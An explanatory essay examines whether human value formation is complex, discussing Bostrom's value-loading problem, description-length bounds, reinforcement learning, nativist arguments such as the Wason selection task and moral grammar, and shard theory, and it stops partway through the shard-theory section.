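# Is human value formation a complex process?

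## What it would mean for value formation to be complex

Value formation is the process by which a person comes to have their values, from conception to adulthood. A newborn wants milk, warmth and company, and shows few other preferences. Thirty years later the same person may want her sister to be happy and her local library to stay open, and she may give up money and sleep for either. Psychologists, geneticists and philosophers have long argued about how much of this the genome specifies. Researchers in artificial intelligence have joined the argument because some of them want to build machines that care about what people care about, and people are the only existing example.

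The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised the question in that form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He began from what he called the value-loading problem, which is how to get an artificial agent to pursue a given value as an end. Writing the value out in code seemed hopeless to him, because a programmer who wants a machine to promote happiness has to define happiness, then define the words in the definition, and so on down to arithmetic on the contents of memory registers. Bostrom asked how humans acquire values without anyone doing this for them.

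Bostrom answered with a model that he called oversimplified. In this model, people begin life with some simple preferences, such as a dislike of pain, and with inborn dispositions to acquire more preferences from experience. One such disposition might be to start liking whatever the surrounding culture prizes and rewards. He calls the corresponding method for machines "associative value accretion". It involves building a mechanism that acquires values and putting it in a suitable environment, where the values can accumulate.

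Someone who loves another person wants that person to be well, which requires a concept of a person and a concept of well-being. DNA contains neither concept, only instructions for a brain that will form both over several years in an ordinary human setting. Some inborn mechanism must then make values form around those concepts rather than around others the brain has learned, such as the concept of a flowerpot. A commenter on *The heritability of human values*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, describes this difficulty for fear of death. To produce that fear directly, the genome would need a program that wires whichever neurons come to represent death in a particular brain to the regions that drive fear. The commenter finds this implausible and infers that any such disposition would have to work indirectly, presumably through learning.

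Bostrom gives the example of a newly hatched chick, which within its first day comes to want to be near some suitable moving object. The chick's genes make it imprint, but its experience determines which object it imprints on. Similarly, Harry may care about Sally's welfare for its own sake, but if they had never met, he might have loved someone else, and his ends would have been different.

Bostrom thought the human mechanism for forming values was "probably complex and multifarious" and unpromising to copy, since evolution took eons to produce it and it presumably suits little besides the human brain. Its complexity is a guess, and the time evolution took is weak evidence for it, because a long search can still produce a simple mechanism. His model also starts with *simple* preferences, so it is unclear in what respect the whole process is supposed to be complex.

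### Holding a value, knowing it and complying with it

A value, in the broad sense, is a lasting influence on what someone wants and chooses, including tastes in music and attachments to people and places. In the narrow sense, only moral principles count, such as the conviction that people should keep their promises. The broad sense is better for most questions about value formation, because a child's attachment to her mother and her later sense of fairness may have common origins, and the narrow sense would rule out that possibility by definition. But evidence about one kind of value may not apply to another, so a mechanism that explains why someone likes olives may not explain why someone returns a lost wallet.

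*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on fitting AI systems to human values and found that most never define values and use "preferences" as a stand-in. But a preference for one answer over another on a screen may reflect haste rather than a value.

To instill a value is to bring a person or machine to hold it, which takes more than knowing what the value is. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, imagine a sociopath named Anthony who reads up on the psychology of altruism and wishes that he wanted to help people, as most people apparently do. Anthony knows the value and would even like to have it, but he doesn't hold it. Bostrom similarly points out that an AI could understand exactly what its makers meant and be indifferent to it.

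The computer scientist Ernest Davis disagrees about how much this matters. In a review excerpted in *Superintelligence 20*, an online reading guide to Bostrom's book, he argues that understanding human ethics is one of the easier problems in AI, and that once a machine understands morality, it is hard to see why getting it to act morally would be technically difficult. Anthony's case shows that following morality is a further step after understanding it, but that step could still be easy, so the case doesn't refute Davis.

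Compliance can also look like having a value. A boy who shares his toys only while the teacher watches is following a rule he may not believe in. The obvious test is to change the circumstances and see whether the behaviour continues. An article from IEET, a technology-ethics institute, reports a similar argument by Loosemore that a machine probably has the values people taught it if it acts on them in many contexts. This seems reasonable as a claim about evidence, because each new context rules out some other explanation of the behaviour. How much it rules out depends on how different the contexts are.

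### Five things that might be complex

Someone who calls value formation complex could be talking about any of the following.

1. The adult values themselves: how much it would take to write down everything a person cares about and how the items trade off.
2. The innate specification: what the genome builds without learning, including innate drives, which are inborn rules that make some condition rewarding or aversive (sweetness when hungry, for instance).
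3. The learning rule: the procedure by which experience changes connections in the brain.
4. The experience needed: how much of it, and how particular it has to be.
5. The sensitivity of the outcome: how far the adult values would move if one of the ingredients were slightly different.

Value formation can be complex in some of these ways and simple in others, as tastes in food show. Suppose a woman has views on eleven kinds of pickle and thinks only her grandmother made a certain soup properly. A full description of her tastes would fill a book. Suppose also that she began with a liking for sweet and salty things, a dislike of bitter ones, and a rule that whatever fills an empty stomach becomes a little more attractive. Then the innate specification and the learning rule are both short, and the detail comes from some thirty thousand meals. The outcome is also robust, because missing any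 one lunch would have left her with much the same tastes today.

Her brother ate a bad oyster at nineteen and has never touched one since. His aversion is simple to describe and formed in one night. It also depended on a very small difference in experience, because the next oyster on the plate was fine. But the learning mechanism looks more specialised here. He fell ill six hours after the meal and came to loathe oysters, rather than the wine glass, the tablecloth or his dinner companions. The mechanism therefore has to pick out tastes as the likely cause of nausea and link events that are hours apart. This could require a more refined learning rule or an inborn structure that guides it, and either would add to a full description of the mechanism. So a simple value can depend on a complex mechanism, even though a simple mechanism can produce a complex set of values.

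### A bound on description length

The first four items can be put on a common scale. The description length of a thing, K for short, is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints the thing and stops. Mathematicians call it Kolmogorov complexity. A million zeros in a row have a very short program. A record of a million coin tosses almost never has one much shorter than the record itself. For values, this gives

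K(values) ≤ K(innate specification) + K(learning rule) + K(experience) + c

The inequality holds because the right-hand side is the length of a program one could in principle write. The program consists of the shortest program for each of the three ingredients, each marking its own end, followed by a fixed routine that grows a simulated person. This routine builds the newborn brain, applies the learning rule to the experience moment by moment, and prints the adult's values. The shortest program that prints those values cannot be longer than this one. The constant c is the length of the fixed routine, including the chemistry and physics that turn a genome into a brain, and it is the same for everybody.

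Random events in the growing brain have to count as experience, because otherwise the simulation could not reproduce them. The learning rule is itself largely innate, so the first two terms are parts of the same inheritance, separated for convenience.

The inequality implies that any information in a person's values that the inheritance and the constant cannot cover must come from experience. The human genome has about three billion letters, each worth two bits, so it can hold at most roughly 750 megabytes. Bostrom holds that people's final goals contain more information than the genome could. If he is right, experience supplies the difference. But nobody has measured the left-hand side of the inequality, and nobody could, because no general procedure computes K.

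The formula gives only an upper bound, which is extremely loose for a human life because K(experience) includes every pattern of light that ever fell on the retina, nearly all of it irrelevant to what the person values. We cannot use the bound to infer a complex inheritance from complex adult values, or complex values from a complex inheritance. The formula also has no term for sensitivity.

A process with a short description can still take an enormous amount of computation to run. Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes a hypothetical hundred-state machine that picks out human value by re-running whole evolutionary histories, discarding a hundred billion intelligent species until it finds one that resembles humanity. Its description length would be negligible, but no one could ever have enough computing power to run it. Whether any of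 these kinds of complexity makes values hard to instill is therefore a separate question.

### Whether the values themselves are complex

The first item on the list has its own literature, and people often confuse it with the rest. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that human values are complex in content. According to the Arbital entry on this idea, anyone who tried to write a machine's goals by hand, without letting it consult humans further, would need a large amount of data to get acceptable results. The entry cites the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many people and cultures value for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. The items don't seem to reduce to one another. A machine whose only goal was happiness might grant people some freedom as a means to it, but given enough power, it would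 get more happiness from a vast number of brains set to maximum happiness.

Arbital contrasts values with the pursuit of truth, which has a compact core of preferring hypotheses that are simpler and fit the evidence. Natural selection shaped people to find fruit and avoid snakes, and in the process gave them enough of that core to work out general relativity later. On this view, values have no such core, so good conduct in familiar cases is a poor guide to conduct in unfamiliar cases.

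Part of the argument is that hardly any string of 1,000 bytes can be compressed to even 990, so we should expect clever attempts to reduce value to a single principle to fail. This would be persuasive if human values resembled a random string. But they are produced by a process, and the products of a process often have short descriptions that are hard to find. This argument for the thesis about content therefore depends on how values form, a question the thesis is supposed to be independent of.

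A related claim is that value is fragile, meaning that a small error in copying someone's finished values could ruin the result. The LessWrong wiki's *Complexity of value* compares value to a telephone number, where getting nine of ten digits right does not connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend. Fragility is different from sensitivity, the fifth item above, which concerns how a slightly different childhood would affect the values a person forms. Values that almost every childhood produces could still be fragile.

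Muehlhauser and Helm use psychology to argue for the same conclusion, that human values are "dynamic, complex, and difficult to specify". In one experiment they describe, researchers showed men two photographs of women's faces, asked which was more attractive, and then by sleight of hand gave them the face they had turned down. Few noticed, and those who missed the switch readily explained why they preferred the face they had been given. This is good evidence that people cannot reliably report their own values, but weaker evidence that those values are complex, because people can be just as unaware of a simple rule they follow. Muehlhauser and Helm also cite evidence from neuroscience that the brain uses more than one process to value an option, but this is evidence about how people choose more than about what they want. They also allow that the values people would have after full reflection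 might be simpler than their current ones.

Some of the difficulty applies to other goals as well as human values. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, points out that even the goal of making as many paperclips as possible is badly underspecified. It doesn't specify whether staples count, or whether a clip twenty nanometres long counts even though it could never hold a sheet of paper. Any goal that is a bit abstract needs more detail than a programmer could supply beforehand.

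The philosopher Toby Ord doubts the thesis for a different reason. In a comment on *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*, a forum post that accepts the thesis, he observed that belief in complex value fits naturally with moral anti-realism, the view that there are no moral facts independent of human attitudes. If value depends on what humans are like, it can be complex because they are. Moral realism, the view that there are such facts, fits more naturally with simple value, since we expect fundamental truths to be simple. In a survey of philosophers, 56.3% accepted or leaned towards realism and 27.7% anti-realism. Ord thought that even specialists should not be more than 70% confident in either view, and that amateurs on the forum had even less reason to be 98% confident in anti-realism.

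One reply was that specialists in the field split much more evenly, 42.5% to 38.2%, but Ord said this made little difference to his point. A commenter on *Superintelligence 20* challenged the link between realism and simplicity, arguing that moral truth might be less like physics, which is simple, and more like zoology or history, which are not.

Ord's caution seems fair, but it concerns what is really worth valuing. People could want many unrelated things even if there were a single elegant moral truth. An account of value formation has to explain what people want. Those wants could be as intricate as Yudkowsky thinks and still develop from a small amount of inherited information, as long as experience supplies the rest.

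### Learning from reward

The learning rule has so far been unspecified. The best-known candidate comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how an agent can learn from rewards.

An agent passes from one situation to another, acts, and now and then receives a reward, which is just a number. For each situation it keeps an estimate of how much reward is still to come. By convention this estimate is V, for "value", which is unfortunate, because V is a forecast and not something anyone cares about. Learning consists of correcting the forecast, and the size of the correction depends on the prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected:

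δ = r + γV(next) − V(current)

Here r is the reward just received, V(current) is the forecast for the situation the agent was in, and V(next) is the forecast for the one it has moved to. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If δ is positive, things went better than forecast, and the agent raises V(current) by a fraction of δ set by the learning rate.

Say a toddler hears the biscuit tin open and then gets a biscuit, worth a reward of 1. Nothing else happens after that, so V(next) is 0. Let the learning rate be 0.1. The first time, the toddler's forecast of reward on hearing the tin is 0. The error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the forecast rises by a tenth of that, to 0.1. The second time, the error is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the forecast rises by 0.09 to 0.19. The third biscuit takes it to 0.271. The error shrinks each time, and after twenty-two biscuits the forecast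 passes 0.9.

The term with γ lets this spread backwards in time. Once the tin's forecast is close to 1, footsteps towards the kitchen begin to matter too, even though no biscuit comes with them. With γ at 0.9, the error on hearing them is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, and their forecast moves from 0 to 0.09. A single reward can thus give importance to a long chain of signs and actions that lead to it. Some dopamine neurons appear to signal something much like δ.

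The whole rule fits in a line or two, so its description length is tiny, but it takes r as given. In a brain, evolution has to determine which events count as rewarding, and that list might have five entries or five thousand.

Bostrom also objected to this as a way of acquiring values. He argued that the agent learns which situations lead to reward, and that its final goal, in so far as it has one, is always reward. If people worked like this, no one would come to care about a sister's happiness for its own sake; they would only learn that making her happy leads to reward. Whether the objection applies to people depends on what reward is for them. It could be a goal that they represent and pursue, or a signal in the brain that strengthens whatever thoughts and actions led to it. Such a signal may leave people with wants that have nothing to do with reward, much as a teacher's praise can leave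 a student with a love of geometry.

Petersen finds a more general puzzle here, which he traces to David Hume. If an agent changes a final goal for a reason, then the old goal fell short of some standard, and that standard seems to have been the true final goal all along. If the agent had no reason, the change was arbitrary and hardly counts as learning. Yet Scrooge does seem to finish with better final goals than he started with. Petersen's answer is that people start with vague final goals and make them more specific, guided by how well their goals and beliefs fit together. He also suggests that an agent that has to trade off many separate reward signals might acquire a complex goal that no single signal could give it. He suggests that evolution did roughly this with people, through rewards for eating, mating and so on. This leaves open how many such signals people have and how finely evolution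 shaped them.

### Four views

The main accounts of human value formation place the complexity in different parts of the process. The first holds that people are born with elaborate machinery that predisposes them to certain values, which experience mostly selects and adjusts. Shard theory, which *The heritability of human values* criticises as a relatively blank-slate view, holds that a few crude rewards and a general learning process are enough to produce human values. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety and neuroscience, argues that a complicated inborn reward system trains a comparatively simple learner. The last account holds that people take most of their values from the culture around them, and work out what it requires of them with the same general reasoning they use for everything else.

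## The view that upbringing works on elaborate inborn machinery

Nativists hold that capacities such as moral judgement owe most to specific inborn structure, and that upbringing has its effects only because this structure responds to it. They accept that children from different homes often grow up with different values, but they do not infer from this that the homes supply the values and the children start with very little.

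### The lever and the fur coat

Yudkowsky made this case in *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008), an essay on the website Read the Sequences. The title comes from a television episode he had heard about but never seen. In it, a captain finds the lever that makes a captured alien ship dematerialise, pries it off and fits it to his own ship, which can then dematerialise too. In reality, the lever would do nothing without the machinery behind it.

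Yudkowsky thinks people make the captain's mistake about raising children. They credit praise and scolding for how a child turns out, because these are visible and differ between families. Hardly anyone thinks of the machinery in the child's brain as a cause, because it is hidden and much the same in every child.

His main argument concerns animals that grow a thicker coat in cold weather. They need the same instructions for fur as an animal that always grows a thick coat, plus a temperature sensor and some connection between the sensor and the fur. The genes therefore matter, even though an observer might credit only the cold. Similarly, a child who becomes kind when people treat her kindly may need *more* innate structure than a child who would have been kind anyway.

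This works for coats because the genes specify the fur in both cases, but not every response to the environment works this way. A music box needs pins for every tune it plays, whereas a tape recorder can play thousands of tunes without having any of them built in. So a child's sensitivity to upbringing isn't evidence that the inborn machinery is simple or that it is complex. We still need to know whether values are more like fur, which genes specify, or recorded music, which comes from outside the machine.

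Yudkowsky's evidence that children resemble fur more than a recorder comes from language. Children who grow up among adults speaking a jumble of half-languages end up speaking a creole, which has a proper grammar that the adults' speech lacked and that a recorder couldn't have added. He also argues that culture doesn't simply soak in, since a fish can't be raised as a Mormon. This example is less persuasive because it shows only that absorbing a religion takes something fish lack, which could be a powerful general ability to learn.

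Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the position in *Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a baby's simple behaviour doesn't show that its brain is simple. Their examples of what people take for granted include love, a sense of humour, anger at being shoved, and nostalgia for the music of one's childhood. Some children learn to be cruel and others to be kind, and on this view the human brain is predisposed towards both.

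*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, another page of the supplement, shows how much machinery Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. A curious person has an impulse to investigate new things, but she also enjoys following it, approves of enjoying it, and may feel some kinship with a raccoon fiddling with a sealed container. Yudkowsky and Soares count these as separate pieces of the brain's equipment. Separate pieces need not all be inborn, though, and the two writers acknowledge in a note that culture plays a major role in whether people cultivate or endorse their curiosity.

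### Why children learn "don't steal"

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, discussed a more specific case with Yudkowsky in a chatroom conversation that they later published. He began with a story he attributed to psychologists, in which a child steals something and his parents punish him. The child might learn not to steal, or he might learn not to get caught. A few people, such as sociopaths, learn only the second lesson. Most acquire at least some real aversion to stealing, which grows into a general sense of ethics. The punishment is equally consistent with both lessons, and Alexander wondered whether most children learn the first because evolution has disposed people to take punishment as moral instruction.

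Yudkowsky replied with the fur coat example, then said that the genome specifies a stock of parts in advance and that a child happens to be able to build decency from them, though no single switch makes a child decent. The right treatment often gets the child to put the parts together, like ready-made Lego, but not always. He added that he had heard that children in fairly bad circumstances can still develop sympathy for others, but had not seen this in formal experiments.

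Alexander then offered a rival account that requires no specifically moral machinery. In his example, a five-year-old tries to steal a cookie. The boy's brain could adopt either of two rules, "never steal" or "don't steal if you'll get caught". He is a poor judge of when he will get caught, so the second rule keeps getting him in trouble, and he settles on the first and never revises it.

Made-up numbers can illustrate how this could work. Say a stolen cookie is worth 1 to the boy and a punishment is worth −3. If his parents catch him with probability p, he averages 1 − 3p per theft. At five they catch him 80% of the time, so his average is 1 − 2.4 = −1.4, and "never steal" is good advice. By fifteen the chance of being caught may have dropped to 10%, and he would average 0.7 per theft. But he doesn't discover this, because he no longer steals.

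Yudkowsky agreed that something like this could happen with an arbitrary rule. For example, a child might learn never to press a red button, and never find out that pressing it is fine if you also press the blue one. He thought this very unlikely for stealing, where he expected people to have all kinds of inborn machinery. His three reasons were the Soviet Union's attempt to create a new kind of person, an experiment with cards, and "the entire field of experimental psychology". I discuss the first two below as separate pieces of evidence, but the third is too broad to assess.

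Alexander's account has a weakness that Yudkowsky didn't mention. Children drop plenty of rules that their parents enforced as firmly as the one against theft, such as bedtimes. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, Byrnes argues that people seldom learn something in childhood and then get stuck with it. Regional accents and some phobias do last, but people try out many patterns of thought and behaviour as they change jobs, towns and friends. If Byrnes is right, most teenagers would sooner or later discover that they can profit from a careful theft, so something other than childhood training must keep them honest. That could be Yudkowsky's inborn parts, but it could also be guilt that keeps making theft unpleasant, or the penalties that adults face.

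Later in the conversation, Alexander granted for the sake of argument that evolution had built in real morals. Yudkowsky corrected him, saying that people inherit an internal language in which they could write a decent morality, among other things. This is a much weaker claim than that morality is inborn. It helps explain the values people have only if some values are much easier to write in that language than others, and Yudkowsky didn't specify which, beyond saying that empathy and sympathy develop easily in people.

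The one mechanism Yudkowsky sketched is small. He supposed that human ancestors already predicted one another by having their own brains pretend to be someone else's. They could then easily work out what another person would like by noticing how they felt while pretending. If they also tended to feel what they imagined the other person feeling, they would wince when somebody else dropped a rock on his foot. Yudkowsky described this as laying "extremely simple circuits" on top of a lot of earlier machinery. He had reason to keep the circuits simple, because he estimated that the genome has only about 7.5 megabytes for wiring the brain. So even on a nativist account, caring about others might have been a minor addition to an older ability to predict them.

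In *Empathy is not in our genes*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes doubts that even empathy is inborn. She thinks people could come to share feelings through ordinary association. For instance, a baby hears itself cry whenever it is distressed, so the sound of crying alone may come to distress it. Alexander asked how the genome could build concern for others' pain out of settings such as how many connections each neuron makes. Yudkowsky answered that it must, but that nobody can explain how.

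### The New Soviet Man

Yudkowsky called his Soviet example a "facile answer", but he has used it since 2008, and he and Soares call it a classic. They say the Soviet authorities tried to raise perfectly selfless people and failed because human psychology was less malleable than the authorities thought. In terms of the parts list, children lack parts they would need to become the New Soviet Man.

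The Soviet project's failure counts against the theory that whoever controls a child's upbringing can give the child any values. But few people hold that theory, and one can reject it without accepting that people have elaborate inborn machinery. Byrnes thinks people start with no specific values and learn their goals and preferences from reward. He would still expect the Soviet project to fail, because teachers and parents don't control what a child finds rewarding. He imagines a child who enjoys defiant thoughts. She might have 3,000 of them a day and find each one rewarding. Her parents praise her only a few times a day, sometimes for the wrong thing, and she may not like the praise.

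The view that people learn their values from the surrounding culture can also explain the failure. A boy who heard about selflessness at school and saw his uncle trade favours for scarce goods could learn from both, and his uncle's example was probably more useful to him.

It is also unclear how good the experiment was. A commenter on the Alexander and Yudkowsky conversation leaned towards thinking such projects don't work, but suspected that few people had seriously tried and that those who had were bad at it. Yudkowsky and Soares cite no measurements of how selfless Soviet children became, or how they compared with children elsewhere. To test a parts list, one would also want to know which values the children did take up. If the same schools had put equal effort into teaching patriotism and selflessness, and had succeeded only with patriotism, that would be some evidence about the parts.

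### Cheaters and the four cards

Yudkowsky's second reason came from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966. An experimenter shows you four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides read A, G, 7 and 8. The rule to test is that if a card has an A on one side, it has a 7 on the other. You have to choose only the cards you need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

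The answer is the A and the 8, because the A might not have a 7 on its back and the 8 might have an A. Nothing on the back of the 7 or the G could break the rule. Sperber, Cara and Girotto (1995) report in *Relevance theory explains the selection task* that only about 10% of people get this right. Most choose the A alone, or the A and the 7.

Suppose you are a police officer in a bar, and each card shows a customer's drink on one side and age on the other. The visible sides read beer, Coke, 24 and 16, and the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18. Most people see at once that they should check the beer drinker and the sixteen-year-old. *Reason and less*, a review of research on reasoning, reports that correct answers rise from roughly 6% with arbitrary rules to roughly 80% with rules like this one.

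The psychologist Leda Cosmides got similar results with an unfamiliar rule, which suggests that familiarity doesn't explain them. In her story, the men of a tribe prize cassava root as an aphrodisiac, and a man may eat it only if he has a tattoo on his face. Most participants correctly chose to check the man eating cassava root and the man without a tattoo. Cosmides concluded that people have an evolved mechanism for reasoning about social contracts, which picks out anyone who may have taken a benefit without meeting the requirement for it.

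Cosmides and Tooby (2015), in *Adaptations for Reasoning About Social Exchange*, explain why this would matter beyond card tasks. Trading favours benefits people and is much simpler than seeing or speaking, so a strong general intelligence should be able to handle it without special machinery. If evolution built special machinery even for this, general intelligence is probably weaker than most psychologists think, and special machinery more common.

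Sperber and colleagues explained the results differently, arguing that people hardly reason about the cards at all. People work out what the speaker means, as they do in any conversation, and choose the cards that seem relevant to it. In one of their stories, the prince of a small country boasts that it has no economic problems and says that anyone of working age there has a job. Listeners take this as a denial that there is unemployment, so they look for unemployed people and choose the cards for the 32-year-old and the person without a job, which happen to be the right ones. A ban on under-age drinking similarly makes people think of under-age drinkers.

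The theory predicts that people will do well on rules that have nothing to do with cheating if the story draws attention to the exceptions. Sperber and colleagues tested this four times.

| Rule | Correct when the story stressed exceptions | Comparison task | Correct in comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| If a woman in the sect has a child, she has had sex | 78% | Standard letters and numbers | 26% |
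| If a volunteer is male, he is married | 65% | If a volunteer is male, he is dark-haired | 16% |
| If a person is of working age, he or she has a job | 70% | If a person is over 65, he or she has no job | 25% |
| Any card with a 6 on its front has an E on its back | 57% | The same rule with a different story | 5% |

The groups were small, between 17 and 27 people each, but the differences were large. The last experiment especially damages the argument from cheating, because it used an abstract rule about numbers and letters. In the story that worked, a card-printing machine had malfunctioned, and a 6 with an A on the back would mean it was still broken.

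Cosmides and her colleagues also drew evidence from rules with their two halves switched. When people are asked to look for violators of the offer "If you give me your watch, I'll give you $10", they choose the cards for the person who took the $10 and the person who didn't hand over a watch. These aren't the cards to choose under strict logic, so Cosmides's group inferred that people were looking for cheats regardless of the instructions. Sperber and Girotto (2002), in *Does the selection task detect cheater detection?*, reply that anyone who hears the offer takes it to work both ways, and that the two cards are correct on this reading.

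They also objected to later experiments that asked people outright which cards might represent a cheater. In their own version, 68% of people chose correctly when looking for cheaters. The figure was 73% for gliders (flying vehicles without engines), which nobody supposes evolution prepared us to detect, and 91% for an invented category of food that isn't Italian.

None of this shows that cheater detection is learned. Sperber and colleagues agreed that evolution would have favoured people who were good at it, and thought an inborn mechanism might well exist, but argued that the card task couldn't reveal it. Cosmides and Tooby answer that they have tested each alternative and that none fits all the results. They point out that children detect cheaters by the age of three or four, that people who hunt and garden in the Amazon do it as reliably as people in market economies, and that the ability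 is separable in the brain from other kinds of reasoning.

These findings are better evidence than the adult card results, but a general learning ability could produce them too. Cosmides and Tooby themselves say that social exchange occurs in every documented culture and in almost every life, so children everywhere get plenty of practice at it. Separability in adults isn't decisive either. Brain damage can destroy the ability to read and leave speech intact, even though writing is too recent an invention for reading to have its own inborn machinery.

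Detecting cheaters is also different from caring about fairness, since a swindler may be excellent at spotting other swindlers. Cosmides and Tooby chose to study reasoning because they considered it the hardest case for their view, and they regard the inborn organisation of motives and emotions as beyond serious doubt. But their claim about motives and emotions is the one that most needs evidence when the question is where values come from.

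### Moral grammar

The legal scholar John Mikhail proposed a nativist theory that is more directly about moral judgement. He modelled it on the linguist Noam Chomsky's idea that children are born with a universal grammar, a set of principles that limits which languages they can learn. Mikhail argued that they are also born with a universal moral grammar.

Mikhail relied heavily on trolley cases. Suppose a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Most people think it permissible to pull a switch that diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one person, but wrong to push a man off a footbridge into its path, although this too would kill one and save five. Few can give a principle that covers both answers. Mikhail proposes that people unconsciously analyse an action into its goal, the means to that goal, and its side effects. Pushing the man uses harm to him as a means, whereas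 the death on the side track is a side effect.

The argument from poverty of the stimulus begins with the observation that children come to make distinctions of this kind. Even three- and four-year-olds take account of whether someone meant to do harm. Parents don't teach the underlying principle, since they can't state it. They mostly comment on particular acts ("Don't hit your brother"), and these comments would fit many other principles equally well. So children must bring something to the task that favours the principle they end up with.

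This is the creole argument applied to morality, where it is weaker. With creoles, we can compare the adults' speech with the children's and see that the children added something. Nobody has a comparable record of moral education, so it is hard to know how poor the stimulus is. Parents who can't state a principle may still follow it consistently when they get angry about some accidents and not others, and a child could learn from that pattern. Some researchers argue that ordinary statistical learning is enough to extract moral rules from such evidence.

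Even if children bring something to the task, it need not be a moral principle. To predict what people will do next, children already have to distinguish what people intend from what merely happens. A child who can do this and dislikes people who mean harm would have much of what Mikhail's theory requires.

### What the view predicts

The other views also allow for some inborn structure, so a nativist has to predict more than that upbringing has limits. The clearest prediction is that some rules should take hold better than others even when they are taught the same way. Suppose experimenters teach young children two new prohibitions, one against taking a certain kind of token from other children and one against pressing a red button. They match the punishments and the chances of getting caught, then stop enforcing both rules. If Yudkowsky is right about stealing, the children should respect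 the first rule for longer and extend it to new objects more readily. On Alexander's account, there should be no difference. The children would already have years of experience with toys and owners, though, so the result would be more convincing the younger they were.

A difference would still not separate this view from Byrnes's, because inborn rewards could make one lesson more attractive than the other. Nativists such as Cosmides, Tooby and Mikhail also expect special structure in how people *think* about social life. If they are right, children should arrive at certain distinctions, such as the one between harm as a means and harm as a side effect, even when nothing in their experience favours those distinctions and no reward depends on them. Children should also fill the gaps in poor evidence in the same way wherever they grow up, as the children who create creoles do with grammar.

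## The view that crude rewards and general learning are enough

Shard theory holds that children can become decent adults without any inborn moral distinctions. Its main authors are Quintin Pope, a doctoral student in machine learning, and Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. *Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022), a series of essays on the LessWrong forum, argues that the genome supplies some crude reward circuits and a general way of learning, and that these produce values over years of ordinary life.

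A shard is a set of learned influences on choice, formed by similar past rewards and triggered by certain situations. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary, uses friendship as an example. Someone tells a joke and sees a friend smile, which sets off a reward signal. The signal strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to spend time with the friend. After many such moments, the person has a friendship shard, which affects what they do when the friend is around or comes to mind.

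### Three assumptions about the brain

The first assumption concerns the cortex, the outer layer of the brain that does much of a person's perceiving and planning. The genome lays out its regions and the main connections between them, but the fine wiring within each region starts out roughly random. Pope told the AXRP podcast (Filan, 2023) that the genome does give the cortex structure at birth, but that this structure contains little information about behaviour. His examples of what the genome does specify are simple, such as the circuits that keep the heart beating and the flinch from something painful. This assumption is the most disputed of the three, and brain studies can test it.

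The second assumption is that the brain learns by self-supervised prediction. It constantly predicts what the person will see, hear and feel next, and adjusts itself when the prediction is wrong. This needs no teacher, because the brain can check each prediction against what the person then senses. Over months and years, a child builds a working model of the world this way.

The third is that the brain also learns by reinforcement. Hard-coded circuits send out a reward signal when they detect something simple, such as sugar on the tongue or perhaps a smiling face.

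Pope thinks these processes account for most, but not all, of what people learn in a lifetime. For example, babies probably pay extra attention to faces, which is neither a reward nor a prediction but affects what they learn about. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller has used evidence from twins to argue that the theory treats newborns as blank slates. Pope rejects this. His starting guess for any trait is that genes and environment matter about equally, and he thinks genes act mostly by adjusting rewards. Someone whose reward circuits respond strongly to sugar, for instance, is more likely to grow up fond of sweets.

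Pope told Filan that the main lesson he draws from shard theory is that very simple processes can produce very complicated values.

### How a child comes to want juice

Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who likes juice. At first she has only reflexes and random movements. One day a pouch of juice is within reach, her hand closes on it, some juice gets into her mouth, and a hard-coded circuit detects the sugar and sends a reward signal.

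Some mechanism then has to assign credit to part of the brain's recent activity. David Udell's overview, also titled *Shard Theory* (2022), uses a lollipop instead of juice and suggests a rule simple enough for the genome to specify. The rule strengthens everything that was active in the last thirty seconds, except what was already active just before that. It is imprecise, so if the baby happened to kick her left leg on the way to the juice, it strengthens the kick too. But kicking doesn't reliably lead to juice, so later rewards don't keep strengthening it, whereas reaching for a visible pouch usually works. She ends up with something close to a reflex to reach whenever she sees a pouch.

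The reflex doesn't help when the pouch is behind her. But by now prediction has given her a rough model of the room, in which things stay put when she looks away. Suppose she remembers the pouch, turns round and finds it. The reward then strengthens the habit of consulting the model, and after enough repetitions just thinking of juice can get her moving.

Later she learns to imagine actions before she takes them. When she pictures crawling to the kitchen and finding a pouch there, the image triggers many of the same influences as a real pouch would. These influences push her towards the plan, and Pope and Turner describe this as the juice shard "bidding" for it. The original reflex has become part of a larger set of habits for recognising juice, remembering where it is and favouring plans that end with it.

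By this time she also has other shards, including a company shard that grew from being with people. Made-up numbers can show how it might interact with the juice shard. Suppose fetching the juice alone gets 5 points from the juice shard and −3 from the company shard, for a total of 2. Staying with her father gets 0 and 3, for a total of 3. Pulling him along to the kitchen gets 4 and 3, for a total of 7, so she does that. Adding the bids is an assumption of this example, because the theory has no specific rule for combining them.

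Competition between shards also explains some odd adult behaviour, such as hiding biscuits from oneself. Pope points out that a person who weighed biscuits against fitness on one fixed scale would have no reason to hide them, because seeing them wouldn't change her decision. Hiding them makes sense if the sight of a biscuit activates a shard that is otherwise inactive. The shards that favour fitness can then prevail by leading her to keep biscuits out of sight.

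### Why she doesn't want the reward signal

Pope and Turner reject Bostrom's view that an agent that learns from reward must have reward as its final goal. The reward signal strengthens the thoughts that are active when it arrives, and the baby was thinking about a pouch. She had no concept of a reward signal, so she had no thoughts about reward to strengthen.

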